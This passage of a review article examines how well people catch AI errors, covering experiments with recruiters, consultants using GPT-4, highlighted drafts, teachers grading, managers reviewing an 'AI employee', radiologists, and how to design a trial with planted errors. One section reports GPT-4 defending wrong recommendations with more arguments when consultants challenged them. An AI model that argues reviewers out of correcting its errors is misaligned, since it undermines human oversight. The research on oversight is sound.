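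For the good AI, this difference is about half a percentage point. Since 15 in 100 recommendations were wrong, recruiters must have caught about half of them. For the bad AI, the difference is about 22 points out of a possible 25, so recruiters must have caught nearly all of its errors.

| Per 100 applications (rounded) | Good AI | Bad AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, recruiter followed it | 67 | 52 |
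| AI right, recruiter overrode it | 18 | 23 |
| AI wrong, recruiter overrode it | 8 | 24 |
| AI wrong, recruiter followed it | 7 | 1 |
| Implied catch rate | about 52% | about 95% |
| Implied false alarm rate | about 22% | about 31% |

These estimates are rough because the averages come from regressions and each AI's accuracy is rounded. The 95% also looks too high for people who got only 72% of decisions right on their own, unless the bad AI failed on applicants whom people find easy to judge. That is possible because a worse AI may make more obvious mistakes, so recruiters would catch a larger share of them without paying any more attention.

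The false alarms matter more to an employer. Recruiters with the good AI got about 26 in 100 decisions wrong, about 18 of them by rejecting a correct recommendation. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right 85% of the time, about as often as recruiters with the perfect AI. They needed to override the good AI less often, or at least more selectively.

Dell'Acqua argues that firms may get better results from a lower-quality AI. At most, the experiment supports this for a firm that requires a person to make every decision. A firm that cared only about accuracy would have done best to use the good AI without the recruiters. Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the AI more often made recruiters less accurate, but the estimate for yes-or-no decisions is close to zero and very uncertain. The method also assumes that the AI's quality affected accuracy only by changing how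 often recruiters followed it, which is hard to accept because a better AI also gives better advice.

The bad AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience, and by 0.4 points among the others. The perfect AI helped the experienced recruiters less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8), apparently because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement. These comparisons are little more than suggestive, because only 49 recruiters lacked such experience, about a dozen in each group.

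### Consultants and a task chosen to mislead GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomised which of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. About half of the consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would usually get it wrong. They had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

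Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. Of those given GPT-4, 70% did, and of those also given a short introduction to using it, 60% did. Access to GPT-4 therefore made consultants worse at a problem that most of them could solve alone. The introduction did not prevent this and may have encouraged them to rely on GPT-4 more.

These figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because the consultants wrote their own prompts and did not all get the same reply. GPT-4 may have given some of them the right answer, so the share who saw a wrong answer and rejected it was probably lower than the 60% to 70% who answered correctly.

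In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues (2025) later studied consultants' conversations with GPT-4. When consultants checked a fact, pointed out a flaw or disagreed, GPT-4 often defended its recommendation with further arguments and data. The consultants chose when to challenge it, so the analysis cannot establish how much these replies changed their final answers. But it does describe a weakness in the common practice of reviewing AI output by asking the same system to justify it. The reply is not an independent check, and it may be more convincing than the original error.

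GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well solve the brand problem. The accuracy figures therefore cover only one model and one task.

### Highlighting possible errors at Accenture

Both the recruiters and the consultants had to find the AI's errors on their own. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested whether it helps to point reviewers to likely errors (*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024). The experiment had 140 participants, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* by Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer.

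The participants were business researchers at Accenture. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar kind of task for them, and could consult any source. They received text from ChatGPT and the prompts that had produced it, and were told they could use as much or as little of the text as they liked.

Each participant saw one of three versions at random:

- One group saw plain text, as in an ordinary chatbot.
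- For a second group, orange highlights marked statements that might be untrue, and a list in blue below the text gave information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out.
- A third group saw the same warnings, plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt or other sources and was therefore probably correct.

The researchers told participants that the highlights came from a tool that Accenture might develop. In fact, they made the highlights with a mixture of software and human judgement.

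| | Plain text | Errors and omissions marked | Errors, omissions and probably correct text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time compared with plain text | n/a | No significant difference | 43% for the first summary, 61% for the second |

The share of omissions detected roughly tripled. Omissions were hard to notice in the hospital studies too, and with a list of missing facts, the reader does not have to search for them. Even so, participants detected only about half of the omissions the researchers had listed for them. Some may have ignored the list, while others may have decided that a fact did not belong in an executive summary. The article does not explain how the researchers counted a detection, so readers cannot distinguish between these two cases.

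The article gives only relative figures for wrong statements. Participants with plain text missed 31% more errors than those with highlighting in the first summary, and 10% more in the second. These figures are not enough to calculate a catch rate, because a 31% difference could mean miss rates of 20% with highlighting and about 26% without it, or 60% and about 79%. The article also does not report how many errors the text contained, or how often participants changed something that was correct.

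Marking the probably correct text added a lot of time and brought no visible benefit. The groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so the difference between 54% and 48% may be chance, but the results give no evidence that reviewers need reassurance about the good passages. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends marking only the problems, which is sensible on this evidence.

#### What happens when the highlighter is wrong

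People had helped produce the highlighting in the experiment, so it was better than a company could expect from software alone. A real tool would miss some errors and flag some correct statements. Reviewers might then treat unmarked text as safe, much as students in Skitka's flight simulation missed events that their automated aid did not report. The researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, which could have tested this, but the article does not report results for those errors separately. It is therefore unclear whether highlighting made participants less alert to errors in unmarked text.

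After the task, all three groups gave similar answers when asked if they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, who led the MIT side of the work, interprets this as overconfidence. The survey item is weak evidence for that because participants were not asked how many errors they thought they had caught, so their confidence can't be compared with their performance. The highlights may have helped with the task without teaching participants what to look for next time.

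The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text. MIT Sloan Management Review attributes this to anchoring. He and colleagues gave the same explanation for cardiologists who stayed close to the first reading they saw. People also have good reason to keep most of a usable draft, so similarity alone does not show poor reviewing. But when they keep most of a draft, an error in it has a good chance of surviving.

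### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Labelling work with its source could affect how closely a reviewer checks it, even though the label, unlike highlights that mark possible errors, gives no information about the errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this effect on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work from their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI grading system. Teachers then gave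 their own mark.

The stakes were low. Half the teachers finished the survey within about seven minutes, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey.

The main measure was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would score 3 on this measure, and one who fully corrected it would score 0.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
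|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average distance from the fair mark. This often-quoted 22% applies only to harsh marks and depends on adjustments for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for chance differences between the groups is reasonable, and the effect was also statistically significant with fewer adjustments (*p* = 0.022), but its exact size is uncertain.

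When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide and includes an increase in distance larger than the one for harsh marks. The best evidence that the label's effect differed between lenient and harsh marks is a combined analysis, in which the researchers found a significant difference between the two effects.

#### How much of the error remained

The averages in the table show that teachers left much of the error uncorrected under either label, although news coverage has concentrated on the label. For harsh marks, about half of the three-point error remained, even though teachers had a checklist that made the fair mark easy to work out. For lenient marks, about 60% remained. Teachers came closer to the fair mark when they had to raise a student's mark than when they had to lower it, whoever had supposedly suggested the mark. The Allegheny workers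 also corrected errors better in some directions than in others. With the teachers, though, part of the explanation may be that a teacher can reasonably want to give a student with four wrong answers some credit for effort.

These averages do not give a catch rate. An average distance of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers kept the 5 and the other half gave the fair mark, or that every teacher gave a mark halfway between the two. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says that the AI label reduced "the likelihood of correction", but the main results measure how far marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers corrected them. The experiment also cannot provide a false alarm rate, because no teacher saw a correct suggestion.

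It is also unclear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a strict AI as a competent one, and calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But they report that teachers rated the human colleague as more able than the AI, for both harsh and lenient marks. If teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more able, one would expect them to rate it higher. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify their choice.

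In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou stresses that what teachers said about AI differed from what they did. That difference is safer to rely on than the explanation for it. An organisation whose staff say in a survey that they are sceptical of AI should not conclude that they will correct its mistakes.

The effect on harsh marks appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School presents this as one of the study's most striking findings, but the paper advises caution in comparing the groups because some of their intervals overlap.

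### Managers and an AI employee

The label in the Greek experiment named either a colleague or a machine. Some companies now blur that distinction by giving an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its charts. They then tested whether presenting AI this way changes how managers review its work.

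In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to check five documents with built-in errors. Those in human resources checked job descriptions, and those in finance checked budgets. Everyone in the same field received the same documents, but a randomly assigned introduction attributed them to an AI tool that the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 that reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex. Of the 857 managers who took part, 813 passed an attention check, and 713 of those submitted reviewed documents.

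#### Results for all managers

Managers caught about 41% of the errors, whichever label they saw. Compared with the AI tool label, the AI employee label lowered the catch rate by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 points lower to 4 points higher. The human employee label had the same negligible effect. For managers in general, the label changed error detection by a few points at most, if at all.

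The 41% is the only catch rate for wrong content that any of the five experiments reports directly. It may be too high for managers in general, because it leaves out the 100 who submitted nothing. If those managers had let every error through, the rate would have been about 36%. But managers had only four minutes per document, and they might have caught more errors with more time.

About 70% of the passages that managers flagged were errors. The false alarm rate is unknown because nobody defined how many correct passages a manager could have flagged.

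The researchers also asked whether managers wanted someone else to review the documents. When there was no penalty for asking, almost everyone did. In a second version, managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught under half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Only 46% of those with the AI tool label then requested one, and about 58% made the choice that was best for them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many managers evidently could not tell whether their own review had been good enough, which is a problem for any system that relies on reviewers to ask for help.

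#### Managers whose companies list AI agents

The finding in the abstract concerns only managers who said that their company already lists AI agents on its charts. Among them, the AI employee label lowered the catch rate by about 7 percentage points, from 37% under the AI tool label. The 16% fall in "error catching" that Wiles and colleagues report is a fall in the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right.

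The label also made these managers assign less responsibility for the documents to themselves (by about 9 points out of 100) and more to the AI system (by about 8 points). The researchers argue that managers check less when they feel that someone else is accountable, and that a company cannot discipline an AI as it would a person. The human employee label did not produce the same fall in error detection, so calling the author an employee does not by itself explain the result.

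If the survey's 23% also holds for the managers who submitted reviews, the group had about 160 people, or some 55 for each label. The researchers randomised the labels, but not which companies had AI agents on their organisation charts. Those companies are larger and their managers tend to be less senior, so something other than the chart could explain why the label mattered there. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI, and none produced the same pattern. That makes the organisation chart a more plausible explanation, but a new experiment should confirm it before companies treat it as established.

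In the same group, the AI employee label raised requests for a costly second review by 22 percentage points, from 50%. Wiles and colleagues warn that managers may pass work on instead of checking it. But the label also raised the share of managers who made the right choice for themselves by about 17 points. Managers who saw the label caught fewer errors, so it was reasonable for them to request a second review more often. Whether the company ends up with more mistakes depends on whether it has a second reviewer and how many errors that person catches.

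About a quarter of managers given the AI tool label could not correctly say afterwards who had supposedly written the documents. A label that people barely notice cannot affect them much, so a real AI colleague they had exchanged messages and attended meetings with for months could have a larger effect than a paragraph of introduction.

### Comparing accuracy, highlighting and labels

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers randomised | How much was wrong | Stakes for participants | Catch rate |
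|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | 181 recruiters | Accuracy of the AI | About 15% or 25% of recommendations with an imperfect AI | Pay and an accuracy bonus | None reported; the averages imply about 52% (good AI) and 95% (bad AI) |
| Boston Consulting Group | 758 consultants, about half on the misleading task | Access to GPT-4 | One task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong | A simulated client problem | None can be derived |
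| Accenture | 140 business researchers | Highlighting | Not reported | Simulated company summaries | 17% of omissions with plain text, 48% to 54% with highlighting; none for wrong statements |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Label and direction of the error | Every suggested mark, by three points | A small charity donation | None can be derived |
| Wiles and colleagues | 813 managers, of whom 713 submitted reviews | Label | Errors built into the documents | Tickets that depended on their choice about a second review | About 41% under every label |

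Highlighting made the largest difference to how much reviewers caught, which makes sense because it is the only one of these changes that gives them information about particular errors. But much of the credit belongs to whoever prepared the highlights. In a company, that would usually be another AI system, and reviewers would still need a way to find the errors it missed.

The two labelling experiments measured different things, which may explain why an AI label affected teachers reviewing a harsh mark but not managers as a whole. The managers had to find errors scattered through several pages, while the teachers had a checklist that already showed what was wrong and only had to decide how far to move the mark. A label could make people more reluctant to overrule a suggestion without affecting their ability to find mistakes. In both experiments, the label's effect was small compared with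 the errors that remained under every label. Managers missed about 59% of the errors even when they thought a human had written the documents, so most of the missed errors would remain if a company stopped calling its AI an employee.

Consultants would have done better to ignore GPT-4 on the brand problem, while recruiters would have done better to follow the good AI every time, so neither general trust nor general suspicion would have worked for both tasks. The recruiters knew exactly how accurate their AI was, yet they rejected about a fifth of its correct recommendations and accepted about half of its wrong ones. A reviewer who knows an AI's accuracy can estimate how many errors to expect, but still has to work out which recommendations are wrong.

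## Why laboratory rates differ from workplace rates

The recruiters' "good" AI was wrong about 15% of the time. In laboratory experiments the share of wrong outputs is often much higher, because each volunteer takes part for only an hour or so and researchers need enough errors in that time to measure how many are caught. At work, a reviewer may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors. The two settings also differ in how much reviewers know about each case, how rushed they are and who checks the work after them. Some of these differences make the catch rate higher in the laboratory than at work, and others make it lower.

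### Catch rates in the laboratory

Some of the lowest rates come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Even very experienced radiologists gave the right category for fewer than half of the mammograms that the supposed AI had labelled wrongly. Moderately experienced radiologists did so for 24.8%, and inexperienced ones for 19.8%. All three groups may have noticed more errors than that, since a radiologist who rejected the AI's category but chose another wrong one still counted as wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not measure how well the radiologists read mammograms without the AI, so some of the failures may be due to hard mammograms.

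Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in brain arteries. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 readings with the AI, so the contrast with the mammogram experiment may be partly due to chance.

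*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an AI is getting worse. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

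Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also the share of AI errors they caught there. That share was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who had to commit to their own answer first. Guessing would have caught 50%, since there were only two possible answers. The second group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the participants had not become worse at hearing heart murmurs. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had deteriorated.

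Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants caught 82% of mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required applying the rules on which emissions count. One correct figure also required specialist knowledge to judge, and 79% of participants wrongly rejected it.

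The catch rate ranged from 31% to 82% even though the people, task and screen were the same. The paediatric discharge trial found almost the same spread in live work. A difference between one laboratory figure and one workplace figure may therefore reflect the errors in each study more than the settings.

Results were more favourable in a cardiology trial. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with it and 24.3% of those made without it.

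O'Sullivan and colleagues write that cardiologists overseeing AMIE identify its hallucinations "most often". The trial can't establish this, because only the cardiologists using AMIE counted hallucinations. They reported none in 91.6% of cases, but those cases would include any hallucinations they overlooked. The evidence from Davis has the same gap, because doctors there rated their own AI-drafted notes. The AMIE trial does show that cardiologists with AMIE produced better assessments than cardiologists without it, when both had the original scans and test data to check against.

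### The same cancers in the clinic and in the laboratory

The studies above used different people, tasks and errors, so comparing their rates does not isolate the effect of the setting. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) offers the closest direct comparison. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a test case. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on one, the researchers revealed that the patient was fictitious. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

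The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic, but an average of 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. All 15 were therefore visible, at least to a reader looking for cancer in a set where half the women had it.

The study measured how well people find a rare problem, which is only part of reviewing an AI. Although the images carried overlays from computer-aided detection software, the study did not test how radiologists respond to an AI's output.

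Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, made a similar comparison but included AI. They compared the original screening decisions on 758 old mammograms from a Swedish hospital with those of three radiologists in a reader study. Half of the mammograms came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The three read every mammogram without AI and, at least six weeks later, with it.

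| Study and setting | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | 30% | 20% |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 12% | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, reader study without AI | 19% | 33% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, reader study with AI | 25% | 14% |

In both studies, radiologists missed at most about half as many cancers in the laboratory as in the workplace. They also flagged more healthy women, though the increase was not statistically significant in the study by Evans and colleagues. A lower threshold for flagging a case produces this pattern.

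The threshold may not explain the whole difference. The two rates give a *d′* for the radiologists in the American study of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the threshold had changed, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic instead of 30%. Hurry or distraction may explain the remaining gap, and so may chance, since the clinic figures are based on 50 cancers and 50 healthy women.

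In the Swedish comparison, *d′* moved the other way. It was about 2.4 in the original screening and 1.3 in the reader study without AI, so the original radiologists missed more cancers but were much better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They could see each woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported. The radiologists in the reader study had neither, nor any earlier images. Two of the three also co-wrote the paper. Looking only at missed cancers would suggest that people perform better in the laboratory, although their *d′* was lower there.

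Adding the AI moved the readers back towards the original decisions. The researchers had set the AI to flag about as rarely as a radiologist does in ordinary screening. With the AI, the readers found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. They also raised far fewer false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that an AI's threshold shifts the reader's threshold towards it.

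### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

A person who has just seen 200 harmless images has good reason to think that an odd shape in the next one is harmless too, so she needs stronger evidence before she reports it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was no smaller among professionals than among novices.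 People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

How much a change in error frequency could matter follows from the formula for the best threshold. Suppose that a reviewer with a *d′* of about 1.5 always uses that threshold, and that all mistakes are equally bad:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 22% |
| 30% | 59% | 9% |
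| 5% | 12% | 0.4% |

The reviewer's skill and effort are the same in every row. Real reviewers' detection rates should not drop this far if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. The American radiologists still found 70% of the cancers when only about 1% of women had one, which implies that they treated a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

Laboratory experiments may nevertheless exaggerate the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, because the feedback constantly reminds them how rare targets are. A doctor who signs an AI draft seldom learns whether she missed anything. The researchers also found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.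 All the experiments involved searching images, so they do not establish that reviewers of AI-written text respond to rarity in a similar way, though they probably do.

### Other differences between laboratory and work

#### Time and effort

Time pressure probably makes catch rates lower at work. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked, which a doctor with a full waiting room cannot do. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and competing demands to make real oversight harder still. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that little research has tested how time pressure and rarity combine. Among the people checking emissions figures, those who took longer caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. They chose their own pace, however, so the extra time may not have been the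 cause. Laboratory tasks can also be more rushed than office work. The managers who had 20 minutes to check five documents might well have taken longer at work.

Objecting also tends to take more effort at work, where it can mean rewriting a letter or, for the call workers in Allegheny County, getting a supervisor's approval. Even a few seconds of extra typing can discourage objections. Beck and colleagues randomly required some participants to type in the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. These participants flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more errors and rejected fewer correct figures.

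#### Stakes

A doctor whose mistake could injure a patient has more reason to check carefully than a volunteer who earns about £2 for the task. Higher stakes should therefore raise catch rates at work, at least for errors that reviewers are afraid of missing. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a chance of a bonus, and it made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was only £0.75, and nine in ten participants could not win it, so the result is weak evidence about how reviewers behave when a patient could be harmed.

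Other laboratory studies did find an effect of motivation. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward. In the mammogram comparison, Evans and colleagues note that their radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, yet they missed more cancers there. Higher stakes probably help, but in that study they did not make up for the other differences between the clinic and the laboratory.

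#### Independent information

A reviewer at work often has information that laboratory studies leave out. Someone classifying a recorded heart sound cannot examine the patient or ask how she feels, but the call workers in Allegheny County had heard the allegation themselves, and the clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial had just treated the child. Laboratory studies probably understate the catch rate for such reviewers.

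The advantage disappears when a reviewer's whole job is to read AI output. A moderator or claims handler who sees only a model's summary may have less information than the people checking emissions figures, who had the original table.

#### Familiarity with the system

Over months of use, a reviewer could learn where an AI tends to fail, or that checking it is usually a waste of time. The experiments are too short to show which happens. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this did not change how people treated the next seven, but three figures give a reviewer far less experience than months of use would.

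Evidence from longer use is mostly discouraging. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites studies in which staff accepted fewer alerts as the alerts were repeated, and doctors performing colonoscopies responded less to the software's prompts over a series of procedures. Ignoring prompts is different from accepting errors, because a doctor who has stopped responding to an AI will miss its good advice but won't follow its bad advice.

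#### Colleagues and later checks

Most laboratory experiments test one person alone, but at work several people may check for the same error. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and work independently, together they catch 84%. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a laboratory study from 2016, participants found no more cancers when known test cases were added to the work than when two people screened each image.

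Two reviewers who see the same AI suggestion are not independent, so the real gain will be smaller than calculated. A colleague's opinion can also mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. A reviewer who knows that someone else will check may also check less. Laboratory rates therefore probably understate the share of errors a whole organisation catches, and may overstate the share each person catches.

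#### Knowing about the study

Awareness of being tested probably raises the catch rate in the laboratory. Participants in an experiment on AI errors may guess that some outputs are deliberately wrong, which should make them more suspicious than they are at work. The American radiologists had also consented to a study, but each saw only about eight test cases in nine months, and few people could stay on guard for that long.

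### Do laboratories overstate failure?

The case that laboratory and workplace rates differ is strongest for the escape rate, the share of all AI suggestions that are wrong and go uncaught. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong category for about 80% of those, so the escape rate was up to 24%. If an AI is wrong only 2% of the time, its escape rate can't exceed 2%, even if reviewers catch none of its errors.

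Screening readers can overlook many of an AI's misses and still find more cancers in total with its help, provided that the AI misses few and points out others that they would not have seen. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses two studies that show how this can happen. In one, ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. When they used it, their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. In the other, the Swedish screening trial MASAI, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, with no sign of more cancers surfacing between screening rounds.

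Catch rates in live work are not clearly higher than in laboratories, as they should be if laboratories made people look worse at catching errors than they are. In 16 Kenyan clinics that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of the 115 ended up in the final record. The clinicians therefore stopped at most 42%, which would be an ordinary result in a laboratory. (A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure, but that is a measure of harm, not of the catch rate.) The workers in Allegheny County went against 43% of wrongly mandatory labels, which overstates how many errors they caught.

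The Kenyan clinicians and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment faced different errors and had different information, and the kind of error alone can change a catch rate by 50 percentage points. These field results therefore don't show that laboratory experiments overstate catch rates, either.

Laboratory studies may underestimate or overestimate how well reviewers catch errors, depending on the job. Studies without any patient probably underestimate how well a clinician catches invented statements in a draft about a patient she has just seen. But if someone is approving a long queue of outputs that are nearly always right, with no other source of information, an experiment in which a third of the outputs are wrong probably overestimates how well she catches errors. Many AI products are moving towards this second kind of work as models make fewer errors.

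A direct test would repeat the American mammogram study with AI errors in place of the cancers. The same reviewers would check the same wrong outputs once in their ordinary work and once in a laboratory set. No one appears to have published such a test.

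## How to design a trial with planted errors

An organisation can't rely on a catch rate measured at another workplace, because the rate depends on what the errors are, how rare they are and what the reviewers know about each case. It can measure its own by planting errors. In an invented example, a travel insurer uses an AI system to read each claim and draft a decision, which one of 84 reviewers then approves or changes. Each reviewer handles about 50 claims a day, and a small audit suggests that about 1% of the drafts are wrong.

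The insurer wants to know what share of these errors its reviewers catch, and whether they would catch more if they had to write down the amount due before seeing the AI's draft. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who first committed to an answer caught fewer errors, so the insurer can't assume the change would help.

### What to randomise

The insurer randomly assigns 42 reviewers to the current form of review and 42 to the answer-first form. Each reviewer uses only one form, because habits from one would probably carry over to the other if reviewers switched from claim to claim.

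The trial also randomises which claims contain an error, so that the errors don't fall mainly in busy shifts. The insurer prepares 420 test claims, each with a correct draft and a wrong one. Every test claim goes to eight reviewers, four using each form of review. In each group of four, two see the correct draft and two see the wrong one. A difficult claim therefore counts equally on both sides of every comparison.

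Each reviewer gets 40 test claims, 20 of them with wrong drafts, among the 1,000 claims they handle over 20 working days. The other 20 have correct drafts, which let the insurer measure false alarms. They also mean that a reviewer who recognises a test claim can't assume its draft is wrong.

### How many errors the insurer needs

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the insurer needs this many errors:

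*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the result varies from one error to the next. It is largest when reviewers catch half the errors, and zero when they catch all or none. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of an estimate that gives 95% confidence. Because the formula divides by *d* squared, halving the margin requires four times as many planted errors. For an expected rate of 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the trial needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323, planted errors.

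If the insurer waited for 323 natural errors at a rate of 1%, it would need about 32,300 outputs. Someone would have to check every output fully to find the errors, which would take almost 11,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If the insurer planted errors in 2% of outputs, it would need about 16,150 outputs. The greater saving would be in checking time, because the insurer already knows where the 323 planted errors are and does not have to re-check the other outputs.

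Comparing two forms of review takes a different formula. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of errors in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here, 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% requires about 290 errors per group (7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01), and detecting a rise to only 75% requires about 1,250.

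Both formulas assume that each error is an independent test, but 20 errors checked by one careful reviewer tell the insurer less than 20 errors checked by 20 people. The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between reviewers. If each reviewer sees *m* errors, the insurer has to multiply its sample by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

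With 20 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the insurer needs about 840 errors per group instead of 290. Its 42 reviewers per group are enough to provide that. The same correction raises the number of errors needed to estimate a single rate from 323 to about 940. With 840, the insurer could estimate the catch rate under its current form of review to within about 5.3 points.

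| Planted errors per reviewer | Errors needed per group | Reviewers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 410 | about 81 |
| 10 | about 550 | about 55 |
| 20 | about 840 | about 42 |
| 50 | about 1,710 | about 34 |

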